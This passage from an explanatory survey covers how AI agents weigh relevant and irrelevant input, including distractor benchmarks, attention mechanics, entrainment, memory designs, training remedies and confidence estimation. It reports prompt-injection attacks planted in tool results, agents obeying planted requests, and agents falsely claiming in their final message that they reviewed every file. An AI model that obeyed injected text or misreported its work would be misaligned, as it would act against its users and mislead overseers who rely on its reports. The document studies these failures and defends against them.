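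The researchers conclude that current defences largely fail to improve task alignment, though their results are a little more favourable than that. RUP more than tripled *T* on GPT-5.4 mini without lowering *U*, but each task was run only once. On Qwen, it cut *U* from 72% to 48%, which cancelled out the gain in resistance. Task Shield did well on GPT-5.4 mini but was useless on the other two models, where the text containing the cue and the distractor reached the agent in only about 6% of runs. A defence that works for one model may therefore badly impair another, so whoever installs one should measure *U* again afterwards.

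### Questions built around a striking detail

A TAB distractor contains a request, but a detail can also mislead an agent just by prompting a calculation, as the distance does in the car-wash question. All 1,145 trick questions in SaliTrap, which Wu and colleagues released in July 2026, are of this second kind. In one, someone wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. Others involve studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam already sat, paying a supermarket in amusement-park tokens, and navigating by compass in a powerful magnetic field. The questions contain six numbers on average. Within each of the four kinds of trap, models avoided the trap less often when the question contained more numbers.

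The best model's 54.8% isn't an everyday rate, because the researchers selected questions that strong models got wrong. Four such models took turns answering each draft. A draft could go into the set if it sounded natural and the model fell for the trap. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. All four were also among the 12 models in the final test, so the selection may have lowered their scores in particular. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a software vendor's own trial, gives some idea of how much the selection matters. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the plain car-wash question correctly 10 times out of 10 in that trial, but it avoided only 44.5% of the SaliTrap traps.

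The marking is strict as well. A model fails if it points out the problem and then does the calculation anyway, even though the user has had a warning. Kimi-K2 did this on 42% of the questions, almost as often as GLM-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. (The paper also has a "sycophancy index", 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but that figure implies more answers that noticed the trap late than the other categories leave room for, so the plain percentages are safer.)

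Wu and colleagues argue that the models know the relevant facts but fail to apply them. They took the answers in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked again with only the claim, leaving out the story. The models rejected the claim in 90% to 97% of cases. These models had already noticed the problem the first time, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. Answers that raised no objection would better test whether the models know the facts, but the experiment left them out.

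The most effective prompt in the prompting experiment told the model to check first whether the tools and conditions in the question could do the job, and to stop if they couldn't. With this prompt, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. The share of GLM-5.1's answers that raised no objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, so it did have the knowledge in most of those cases. But about 42% of its answers still failed, nearly all of them after some sign that it had seen the problem, so getting a model to notice a problem seems to be easier than getting it to stop. A stricter prompt, which made the model write down whether the task was feasible before going on, did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models wrote the verdict as a formality and didn't act on it.

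One reason to be careful with this remedy is that the researchers tested it on only two models and with nothing else in the prompt, whereas a working agent usually has pages of instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning prompt that got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. The same text scored 0 out of 20 inside one version of a longer prompt from a real product and 6 out of 20 inside another.

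Second, every question in SaliTrap is a trap, so a model that called every plan impossible would get close to full marks, even though it would also refuse to plan an ordinary trip to the shops. A test like this needs matching questions in which the striking detail does matter. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) includes such questions. It uses trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measures how strongly each of seven models leans towards walking. For the coffee shop, the preference for walking should fall as the distance grows. The distance to the car wash should have a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of the last section, because the answer is always to drive.

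None of the seven models behaved that way. The need to bring the car did make them favour driving more, dividing the odds of walking by between 7 and 24,000 depending on the model, but the effect was about the same size at every distance. The models treated a strict requirement as one more consideration, which a short enough walk could outweigh. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven preferred walking however the researchers phrased the question.

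### Useful information that agents leave unread

Agents also fail to use relevant information they have seen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the agent's environment and counted how often it used them. On command-line tasks, the three models they compared saw a file called solution.sh in 79% to 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. On bug fixes in real software projects, they did so in 6% to 17%. In a third set of tasks, which involved everyday apps for messages, music and payments, the help page listed an extra command with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, saw that note in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

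The file's name made little difference. On the bug-fixing tasks, gpt-oss-120b opened a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md slightly less often than one called SOLUTION.sh. The researchers say the agents lack *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, none among the strongest of 2026.

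Agents that leave such a file alone don't seem to do so out of caution, though they could have good reasons to be cautious. Nobody has said who wrote the script or what it does, someone who asks for a bug fix may not want an answer of unknown origin, and using it in an exam would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. The agents preferred their own approach in at most 5% of cases, and in the rest they mostly never mentioned the solution. What an agent writes is an imperfect guide to what influenced it, but the effect of extra reasoning also suggests that caution wasn't the cause. When gpt-oss-120b had more room to reason on the command-line tasks, it used the solution in 37% of runs, up from 11%, whereas extra reasoning should not have made a wary agent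 more willing to use it.

Whether an agent is wrong to ignore the file depends on whether that means not reading it or not running it. Reading it takes almost no effort and might change what the agent does next, so by the standard of the last section the agent should read it unless it is already nearly certain to succeed. These agents weren't, since gpt-oss-120b, for example, failed 57% of the app tasks even though one command would have given it the answer. Running an unknown script without reading it would be a different mistake. The study's measure counts any command that mentions the file, so it doesn't distinguish reading from running.

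When an agent came across the planted solution, asking it whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised use of the solution from 37% to 53%. Telling the agent to look into every file it found, rather than just to explore, raised use from 29% to 37% and also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solution. Removing a dedicated file-editing tool made agents explore more but complete fewer tasks. Three attempts to train a model to follow up on what it finds failed.

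Agents obey irrelevant notes in TAB but overlook complete answers here, perhaps only because the studies used different models. The way the information is presented may also matter. A TAB distractor states its request in full and fits the agent's current task, while a solution file is only a name in a list until the agent opens it. An agent told to open every file will probably also encounter more distractors. The main curiosity experiments had no distractors, so they can't show how that instruction would affect *R*.

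### Distractors that change a judgement

Some distractors carry emotion but contain no request or numbers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 mildly emotional short stories and pictures with no moral relevance, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before existing moral test questions. On dilemmas with no clear answer, the stories changed the models' probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2's probability of choosing the decent option by 30 points.

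Unpleasantness caused only a minor part of that drop. Compared with emotionally neutral stories, the unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model. Much of the drop came from adding an unrelated story, and without the neutral versions, that effect would have been mistaken for an effect of mood.

Unlike the feasibility prompt on SaliTrap, telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and for two of them the context's effect grew. This may be because the SaliTrap prompt gives the model something specific to check, while "ignore what is irrelevant" requires it to work out what is irrelevant, which was already the difficulty.

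The evidence is a weak guide to current agents. Three of the four main models are very small, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is old and shifted less than the others. When choosing between two actions, the models had only three tokens (fragments of words) to answer in, so they couldn't reason first. The study's measure is still useful because TAB records only whether an agent obeyed, while a shift in probability can show that an agent gave weight to an input it should have ignored, or too much weight to one that deserved a little, like the log in the backup_old example.

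### Building a test for one's own agent

Someone who runs an agent can put together a small version of these tests from its ordinary work.

1. Choose tasks that the agent already completes when it has full instructions, and whose results a program can check. For the server, the program can check how much space is free and which folders still exist.
2. Remove one necessary fact from the instructions and confirm that the agent now fails. Put the fact in a file that the agent's own logs show it usually opens.
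3. Add a harmless distractor to the same file. Word it to suit the task, since vague ones are too easy, and make sure it leaves a trace. Ask a colleague who didn't write it whether the agent would have any good reason to obey.
4. Give each task a twin in which the right action is the opposite. In one version the configuration file names backup_old, and in the other it names a different folder and nothing else uses backup_old. An agent that never deletes anything passes the first and fails the second.
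5. Run each task with the cue alone, the distractor alone, both and neither, and once more with some neutral text in place of the distractor. Use the agent's full working prompt and its usual tools, and repeat every version several times, because results vary from run to run.
6. Record whether the agent saw each text. Work out *U* and *R* separately before multiplying them, and treat the twins as a separate score.
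7. Compare the results task by task. As *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) warns, overall accuracy can hide answers that flip when irrelevant text appears. If a distractor turns 12 successes out of 100 into failures and 10 failures into successes, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 22 results have changed. The repeated runs show how many would have changed anyway.
8. Repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the defences.

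A small test can find common faults but can't rule out rare ones. If an agent makes no wrong deletions in 100 independent runs, its true rate of wrong deletions could still be as high as 3%. If a wrong deletion does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, as we assumed for backup_old, any rate above 1% is too high.

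## Finding and correcting the causes of misplaced weight

A test can show that an agent follows distractors or overlooks cues, but the right fix depends on the cause. An agent that loses track of a configuration file among thousands of lines of old output has a different problem from one that treats every request it reads as an order. Both problems involve how much influence a language model gives each part of its input.

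### How attention divides influence

Most current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each token can draw on the tokens before it. The step that does this is *attention*. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much the current token should take from an earlier one, the model compares the current token's query with the earlier token's key and gets a score. It then turns all the scores into weights that add up to one:

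weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

The result is the average of the values, using these weights.

Suppose the agent is deciding what to do with backup_old, and each line it has read is a single token. The scores are invented. The line in the configuration file scores 2 and the log entry scores 0. The agent then reads either the request about date formats, which scores 3, or a hundred dull lines that score 0 each.

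| What the agent has read | Configuration line | Log entry | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two lines only | 88.1% | 11.9% | – |
| Also the request about date formats | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Also a hundred dull lines instead | 6.8% | 0.9% | 92.3% |

The configuration line scores 2 in every row, but it loses weight because the weights must add up to one. An irrelevant passage can therefore reduce a relevant one's influence by scoring high or just by being long.

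Something similar happens in real models. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) gave a small IBM model a prompt with three instructions. The model was supposed to follow only the instruction to count words. In one of its later layers, a wrong instruction received 47.5% of the measured attention, and the right one received 14.5%.

Such percentages don't measure salience on their own, because a weight's effect also depends on the value it multiplies. A weight of 70% on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a weight of 26% on a value of 5 contributes 1.3. A model also has many layers, each with several sets of queries, keys and values, called *attention heads*, that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 heads. After the first layer, each token carries information from earlier ones, so a model can use the user's instructions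 through a later token without attending to them directly.

*AttnTrace* (2025) describes two more problems. Models put a disproportionate share of attention on a few "sink" tokens, which makes averages over the rest noisy. When two passages both push the model towards the same output, they split the attention between them, so each looks less important than it is.

### Locating the input responsible

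A more direct method is to change an input and run the agent again. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) uses a form of this called *input erasure*, which removes part of the input and measures how the model's prediction changes. We can restart an agent from the step before the mistake, with and without the suspect text, and repeat each version several times. If the agent deletes backup_old in 18 of 20 runs whether or not the configuration file names it, the configuration file had almost no salience.

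Editing is often better than deleting, because a deletion also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. To test the configuration file, we could change the folder it names and leave the rest alone.

Removing an input can fail to reveal its influence if something else takes its place. If the former employee pasted "safe to delete" in three places, removing any one of them may change nothing, so we have to remove all three at once. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) describes another case, where a model had to infer a rule from examples and only one example ruled out the alternative. When the correct rule was also the model's default, the model got the answer right without that example, so erasure understated the example's influence. Editing the example to support the other rule would be a better test there.

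Rerunning an agent is slow, so researchers have developed *attribution methods* that estimate each token's contribution. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) sorts them into four families, which perturb the input, fit a simpler model, follow gradients (how sensitive the output is to each token), or break the output down into contributions. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven popular methods by hiding a relevant passage in a large amount of irrelevant text. All tended to assign noticeable importance to the irrelevant text, and the error grew with the length of the input, which is a problem for agents because their inputs are usually long. The researchers' own method was 10% to 30% more accurate and worked on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, which an agent can exceed within a few steps.

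Asking the model is even easier, but the summarising experiment by Trienes and colleagues showed that the answers are unreliable. Repeated runs of one model agreed closely on what to keep (about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the models' own ratings of each topic's importance did not reflect these stable priorities. An agent's explanation of why it deleted a folder can suggest which input to edit first, but the conclusion should rest on the result of the rerun.

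A diagnosis made on one version of a model also may not hold for the next. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) cites work by Peter and colleagues in which the prominence a model gave to different topics shifted between stages of its later training.

### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

Models give a higher probability to a token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this *contextual entrainment* in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked five models simple factual questions, such as what colour a mango is inside, and put a fact about bananas, a fact about Canada, or a single random word such as "Promotion" before the question. The probability of the irrelevant answer, even the random word, could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements raised it more than true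 ones.

These increases seem less alarming given that the starting probabilities were mostly between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. On questions about capital cities, mentioning a wrong capital in the prompt raised its rank among the possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 37th, but the right answer stayed first. Entrainment therefore probably matters most when no answer is much more likely than the others.

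Niu and colleagues looked for the cause by fitting an on-off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads and training the switches to suppress the irrelevant answer with as few heads off as possible. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough. The wrong capital then rose only to 1,290th place, and the model did at most about 3% worse at arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. But each kind of question needed its own set of heads turned off, so using this as a repair would require knowing the kind of question in advance.

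Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models. In the models on which they tested a repair, including a sentence in the prompt raised the log-probability of each of its tokens by 2.02 on average, making a token about 7.5 times as likely. They also found a set of attention heads, 2% to 4% of the total, that contributed to this increase across different kinds of question. Turning these heads off reduced the increase to 1.11, which makes a token about 3 times as likely as it would be without the sentence in the prompt.

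An irrelevant true statement in the prompt lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and turning off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%. The average is misleading because one model without instruction training fell to 7.8% and hardly recovered. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is closer to what an agent would use, fell from 82.8% to 77.7% with the irrelevant statement and rose to 82.2% with the heads off. Turning off the shared heads lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points when the prompt had no added statement.

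Larger models repeated the prompt's sentences a little less readily, but the prompt had more effect on their other answers about similar topics, so it is risky to assume that entrainment, or distraction in general, disappears as models get larger. The largest model in the comparison had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the repair was tried only on models with 7 to 9 billion.

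Text that doesn't contain the answer can also be useful. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions. When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came before the prompt, it favoured "Spanish". A filter that removed every sentence without the answer would have removed the one about Russians.

To check for entrainment in an agent, a tester can replace the suspect word with another of the same kind. For example, if an unrelated note mentions backup_old and the agent picks that folder, the tester can change the name in the note to backup_tmp. If the agent's choice changes too, entrainment is a likely cause.

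### Long transcripts and scattered facts

Agents usually work from a transcript that grows with every action and result. The model rereads the whole transcript at each step, so if every step adds the same amount, the total text it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. Facts also stay in the transcript after they stop being true.

In *SKILL.state*, Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026) replaced the transcript with a structured record. At each step, the model gets the fixed instructions, the current record and the latest observation. It reasons, updates the record and chooses an action, after which the software discards the reasoning. In the main test, the agent had to store, move and ship items in a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves. A noisy version added as many as 50 irrelevant messages per step, such as robots' battery levels.

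| What Gemini-3-Flash works from | Score, 100 steps | Tokens used | Score with 50 irrelevant messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.84 | 1,245,000 | 0.53 |
| Summary and the last three steps | 0.87 | 1,082,000 | 0.96 |
| Structured record and transcript | 0.91 | 1,062,000 | 0.98 |
| Structured record only | 0.94 | 65,000 | 0.98 |

Discarding the transcript cuts the number of tokens by a factor of 16 or more, but it isn't what protects the agent from noise. In the noisy version, which had 50 steps, the summary and the record with a transcript did about as well. Structure matters more when the prompt has to be short. With prompts of about the same length, the record scored 0.94, a summary scored 0.52, and a transcript cut to its latest part scored 0.18.

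The noise was also easy to recognise because battery levels are irrelevant to a customer's order, whereas the hardest TAB distractors are worded to fit the task. The record still did best on two public sets of more realistic tasks, hacking puzzles and customer service. Agents using it solved 54.2% of the puzzles, compared with 46.4% for the next best method.

A structured record can permanently lose a cue. Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when an observation turns out to matter only later, because the agent has already discarded it. Suppose the record for the full disk has fields for each folder's size and last write. At step 3, before it has considered deleting anything, the agent reads in the accounts configuration file that a program looks for invoices in one of the folders. The record has no field for this, so the fact is gone by step 30. Weaker models also damage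 the record. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.42 over 100 steps, and in 68% of its errors it had accidentally overwritten or deleted part of the record.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) presents R3Con, a system that deals with late relevance by reading each document more than once. R3Con first summarises what each document contributes to the task. In the next round, it rereads each original document alongside the summaries of all the others, so that it can recognise the relevance of details it passed over. It then designs a table or other structure suited to the question, fills it in from the originals, and has a coding agent work out the answer.

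One example is a question about how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper cutting in the novel reports an unidentified corpse lashed to a ship's helm. This seems incidental until the ship's log reveals that the captain planned to tie his hands to the wheel. One rival system had dropped the captain's plan before it reached the newspaper cutting, and another no longer retained the deaths on board when it reached the evidence that Dracula was there.

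R3Con answered 70.6% of the questions in CorpusQA, a test that draws on hundreds of documents at a time, compared with 50.8% for the best rival using the same model. Its score fell to 52.6% without the repeated summaries and to 63.2% without the structure, so selecting by relevance contributed more than the structure did. R3Con was more expensive than most of those rivals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did almost as well with Claude Sonnet 5 (70%) but cost 3.7 times as much as R3Con. On legal questions in a second test, R3Con was no better than an ordinary coding agent. These tests all involve answering questions from fixed documents, and an agent that changes files as it works would have to keep redoing the summaries.

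To find out whether length is the problem, keep the task and the cue, cut the old output between them, and rerun the step.

### Training that weakens the influence of the task

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the user's task with "xxxx" partway through and left everything else in place. The models could act or ask what the user wanted, and the prompt mentioned both options. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in simulated science experiments and 94.6% in an online shop.

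The agents acted more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when there was such a step, for example when it had just picked up an object and arrived at a cupboard, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In the shop, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that it must have clicked "grey" for a reason, and bought the grey curtains.

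That reasoning is somewhat plausible, since an agent's earlier actions are evidence of what somebody asked for. In a stronger test in the same paper, the researchers replaced the task with one for which the next recorded action was wrong, and counted how often the model took that action anyway. The rate generally rose as they fine-tuned models on recordings of successful tasks. Over the same period, the models' attention shifted from the task description toward the latest observation.

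This probably happens because an agent can often predict the next recorded action without knowing the task. If a recording has the agent pick up a book, walk to a shelf and put the book on it, the third step is predictable from the first two. Fine-tuning rewards correct predictions whether or not the agent used the task to make them. Training one model to restate the task before acting didn't solve the problem. In one case it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer.

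The proposed remedy is a training penalty called *task-perturbed negative log-likelihood*, or TPNLL. A response's negative log-likelihood is low when the model finds the response probable. For each recorded response, the method calculates this figure with the original task and with a similar but different one, and divides the second by the first:

*ρ* = loss with the replacement task / loss with the original task

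A high ratio means that the response makes sense to the model only for the right task. The penalty applies if the ratio drops below its value at the start of fine-tuning, *ρ*₀:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log *ρ*₀ − log *ρ*)

Suppose the two losses start at 1.0 and 1.5, so *ρ*₀ is 1.5. After some training they are 0.20 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response much better, but it does almost as well when given the wrong task, so the ratio is only 1.1. The penalty is 0.3 × (0.405 − 0.095), or about 0.09. If the second loss had been 0.40, the ratio would have been 2 and the penalty would have been zero.

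On kinds of task that were not in the training data, TPNLL raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6%, and it also helped two other models. The improvement was clear in the science experiments (25.4% to 32.3%), but in the household tasks it was within the variation between training runs. When the replacements were random, unrelated tasks, success fell back to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning. TPNLL removes nothing from the agent's input, so it can't discard a cue, but it requires access to the model's weights and extra computation during training. Someone without that access could try repeating the user's instructions, which raised the alignment scores of two of the three models in the TAB experiments.

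### One bad document among twenty

A small amount of bad content can substantially lower the quality of a model's answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, gave models twenty passages with each question and varied how many contained fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. Qwen2's answers scored 74.1 for quality with no bad passages. The score fell to 61.9 with one bad passage and 47.8 with nineteen, so the first bad passage accounted for nearly half the total drop.

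The researchers describe this with the *Rescorla-Wagner model*, a theory from the 1970s of how animals learn to associate a signal with an outcome. In that theory, an animal learns most from a signal when it doesn't yet expect the outcome. For a language model, let *V* be the share of influence that one type of content already has. Another passage of that type adds about

Δ*V* = *k*(1 − *V*)

where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 0.3 and *V* starts at 0, the first passage adds 0.3, the second adds 0.21 and the third adds 0.147. Each addition is smaller because there is less influence left to gain.

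The formula fits the shape of the results, but this isn't strong evidence that language models work like animals, because any process with diminishing returns would produce a similar curve. The standard version of the theory would also predict no change here, because assuming that the shares add up to one makes its learning term zero. The researchers avoid this by letting another constant vary. Part of the sudden drop may come from the scoring, since half of the quality score measures whether bad content appears in the answer, and none can appear until the prompt contains some.

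The practical point is better supported. If the first bad passage does the most damage, a filter that catches most bad passages may not help much. With filtering, Qwen2's score stayed at 72.7 with one bad passage but fell to 59.9 with four.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, *RW-Steering*, trains the model in two stages. The first teaches it to judge every passage before answering, all in one response. The second adds examples with up to three bad passages in different positions, in case the model fails to catch a few. After this training, Qwen2 scored between 74.1 and 78.2 at every level of contamination. Training the model only to recognise bad passages helped little, which fits the SaliTrap finding that noticing a problem and acting on it are different skills.

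RW-Steering had no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the proportion of bad content was the same in training and testing. It is worth using when that proportion is unpredictable, as it is on the open web. However, the researchers trained only models with fewer than three billion parameters and labelled each passage as either good or bad. The log in the backup_old example is neither, and a model trained this way might learn to ignore it or trust it completely.

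### Text that looks like an instruction

A transformer receives the user's request, a web page and a tool's output as one sequence of tokens. The attention calculation doesn't mark which tokens are instructions and which are material to read. The model has to infer this from wording and position, but a sentence in a notes file can be worded just like a request from the user.

LLMON, the system that Shbita and colleagues tested, puts each instruction and piece of data in its own labelled block. A separate block specifies which instruction to carry out and which data to use. The block markers are special tokens that ordinary text can't produce, so an attacker can't forge them by typing them into a web page.

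A model learns what the labels mean only through training, so the researchers took ordinary training examples and added up to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, keeping the correct answer the same. A model that follows whatever looks most like a command gets these examples wrong. The researchers also included 130,000 examples with hidden malicious instructions, then used several rounds of reinforcement learning.

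The researchers compared two IBM models trained this way with versions trained on matching data in an ordinary chat format. The ordinary versions obeyed malicious instructions planted in tool results in 99.2% and 52.8% of cases, while the LLMON versions obeyed them in 5.6% and 3.1%. In a separate attack by the company's security team, hidden instructions still succeeded about 15% to 20% of the time. In the example with three instructions, the LLMON version of the smaller model gave the correct instruction 23.4% of the measured attention and each wrong one at most 5.6%.

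The two versions of the smaller model were equal in general ability on average, but the larger model scored 79.6 in mathematics with LLMON and 84.1 in its ordinary version. The markers made prompts 7% to 15% longer. Because the study introduced the labels, the distractors and the malicious examples together, we can't tell how much the distractors contributed.

Marked blocks determine whose instructions an agent should follow, but that is only part of deciding what is relevant. An agent trained this way should ignore the request about date formats, because the user never pointed to it as an instruction. But "old backups, can go after the migration" is a claim rather than an instruction, so the agent could still believe it and delete the folder. Some cues are also worded as instructions, such as a comment to run one script before another. The security tests didn't measure whether the models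 still used such cues.

You can test for this kind of confusion by rewriting the suspect request as a statement. If the agent converts the logs when a note contains a request to do so, but not when the note only states that the logs use an old date format, the imperative wording probably caused the conversion.

### Choosing between the remedies

The studies used different tasks and models, so we can't rank the remedies by the size of their gains, but we can compare their requirements and risks.

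| Remedy | Main cost | Tested on | Risk to useful cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off attention heads | Access to weights; a search for the right heads | Short factual questions; models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Low to moderate: about 2 points of accuracy when nothing distracts |
| Structured record (SKILL.state) | Designing the record; far fewer tokens | Simulated work, hacking puzzles, customer service | High for facts whose relevance emerges late |
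| Repeated selection (R3Con) | Reading every document several times | Questions about fixed collections of documents | Lower, because it returns to the originals |
| TPNLL | Fine-tuning with extra computation | Simulated household, science and shopping tasks | Low: it removes no input |
| RW-Steering | Fine-tuning on labelled passages | Questions with mixed passages; very small models | Moderate: good passages may be judged bad |
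| Marked blocks with distractors | Extensive retraining; longer prompts | Prompt-injection attacks; two small IBM models | Unknown for cues worded as instructions |

Most companies that run agents rent a model and can't retrain it or turn off its attention heads. They can still use a structured record, repeated selection, or a combination of the two that avoids the record's worst weakness. The agent can work from a short record but also save the full output of every command to disk and note in the record where each fact came from. Before it deletes backup_old, it can run one command to search the saved output and the original files for the folder's name. This would find the line in the configuration file that the agent read at step 3 and had no reason to write down.

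## Obtaining an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right

After finding the line in the configuration file, the agent still needs to estimate the probability that nothing uses backup_old. Whether it should delete the folder, ask the head of accounts or leave the folder alone depends on that probability, which a language model doesn't provide directly. There are four common ways to estimate it. The access and resources each one requires, as described below, mostly follow the survey by Lin and colleagues.

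| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a probability | Its text output | One short extra answer | The number is too high |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the text | Almost nothing | They reflect doubt about wording |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Its text output | One more answer, or one more full run, per sample | A mistake the model makes every time looks like certainty |
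| A classifier trained on internal activations | The model's internals, and past runs with known outcomes | Almost nothing once trained | It learns features of its training tasks and fails on others |

### Asking for a probability

The simplest signal is the model's *stated confidence*. In one prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a question and its own earlier answer, then picks one of ten phrases without explaining, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). That scale is too coarse for backup_old, where the agent should delete without asking only if its probability of being right is above 0.998. A finer scale would let the model give such an answer but wouldn't make it accurate, and Lin and colleagues note that models favour high, round numbers.

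Stated confidence is usually too high. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read the description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of solving it before they started. All of them overestimated their success rates, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2 on the easier of two sets of tasks) to 41 points (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder set). The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

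An agent that overestimates its chance of being right can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and give a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, their average confidence was 65%, but only 31% of their answers were right. The mean AUROC was still 0.85, so a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time.

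The wording of the request may also affect the estimate. Lin and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which models' reports shifted towards what the other party seemed to prefer. An engineer who writes "that folder is junk, right?" may get a higher estimate than one who asks neutrally.

An agent's final message is a poor guide to how likely the agent is to be right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a set. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final message or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have finished missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. A program can check which files an agent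 opened without relying on the agent's report.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens takes almost no extra computation, but the average mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about phrasing. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) notes that an agent's free-form reasoning looks uncertain because it can be worded in many ways, while fixed formatting and text copied from the prompt look certain. For example, once an agent has written "rm -r backup", the rest of the folder's name gets a high probability, even if the agent nearly chose not to delete the folder.

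The same paper therefore measures entropy over the agent's 17 permitted actions (16 tools and a reply to the user) instead of over tokens. This shows whether the agent is undecided between deleting and asking, but not whether it is right. An agent that has counted the same "safe to delete" note three times may put nearly all its probability on deletion. High entropy can also mean that several actions would work equally well, as Lin and colleagues point out.

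A better use of token probabilities is to put a question about correctness to the model and look at the probabilities behind its reply. In *P(True)*, the model sees a question with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does something similar with a confidence scale from 0 to 9, where each digit stands for a tenth of the range:

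confidence = sum over the digits *d* of P(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05)

Suppose the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.1. The confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.86. Someone who saw only the printed digit would take the confidence to be 0.95 and miss the 10% chance that the model would have answered 3. This scale can't go above 0.95, so an agent relying on it could never justify deleting backup_old without asking.

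Sources disagree about whether closed models give access to token probabilities. Li and colleagues left closed models out because they don't supply the full probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) says these models often return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives, which can be used to estimate the entropy. That may be enough for P(True), which needs only one token, but access varies by provider and model.

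Li and colleagues found that stated confidence at the last step ranked runs better than every token-probability measure in all 15 combinations of model and test. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own text, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85 at that step. The experiments didn't include P(True) or the digit method.

### Comparing repeated answers

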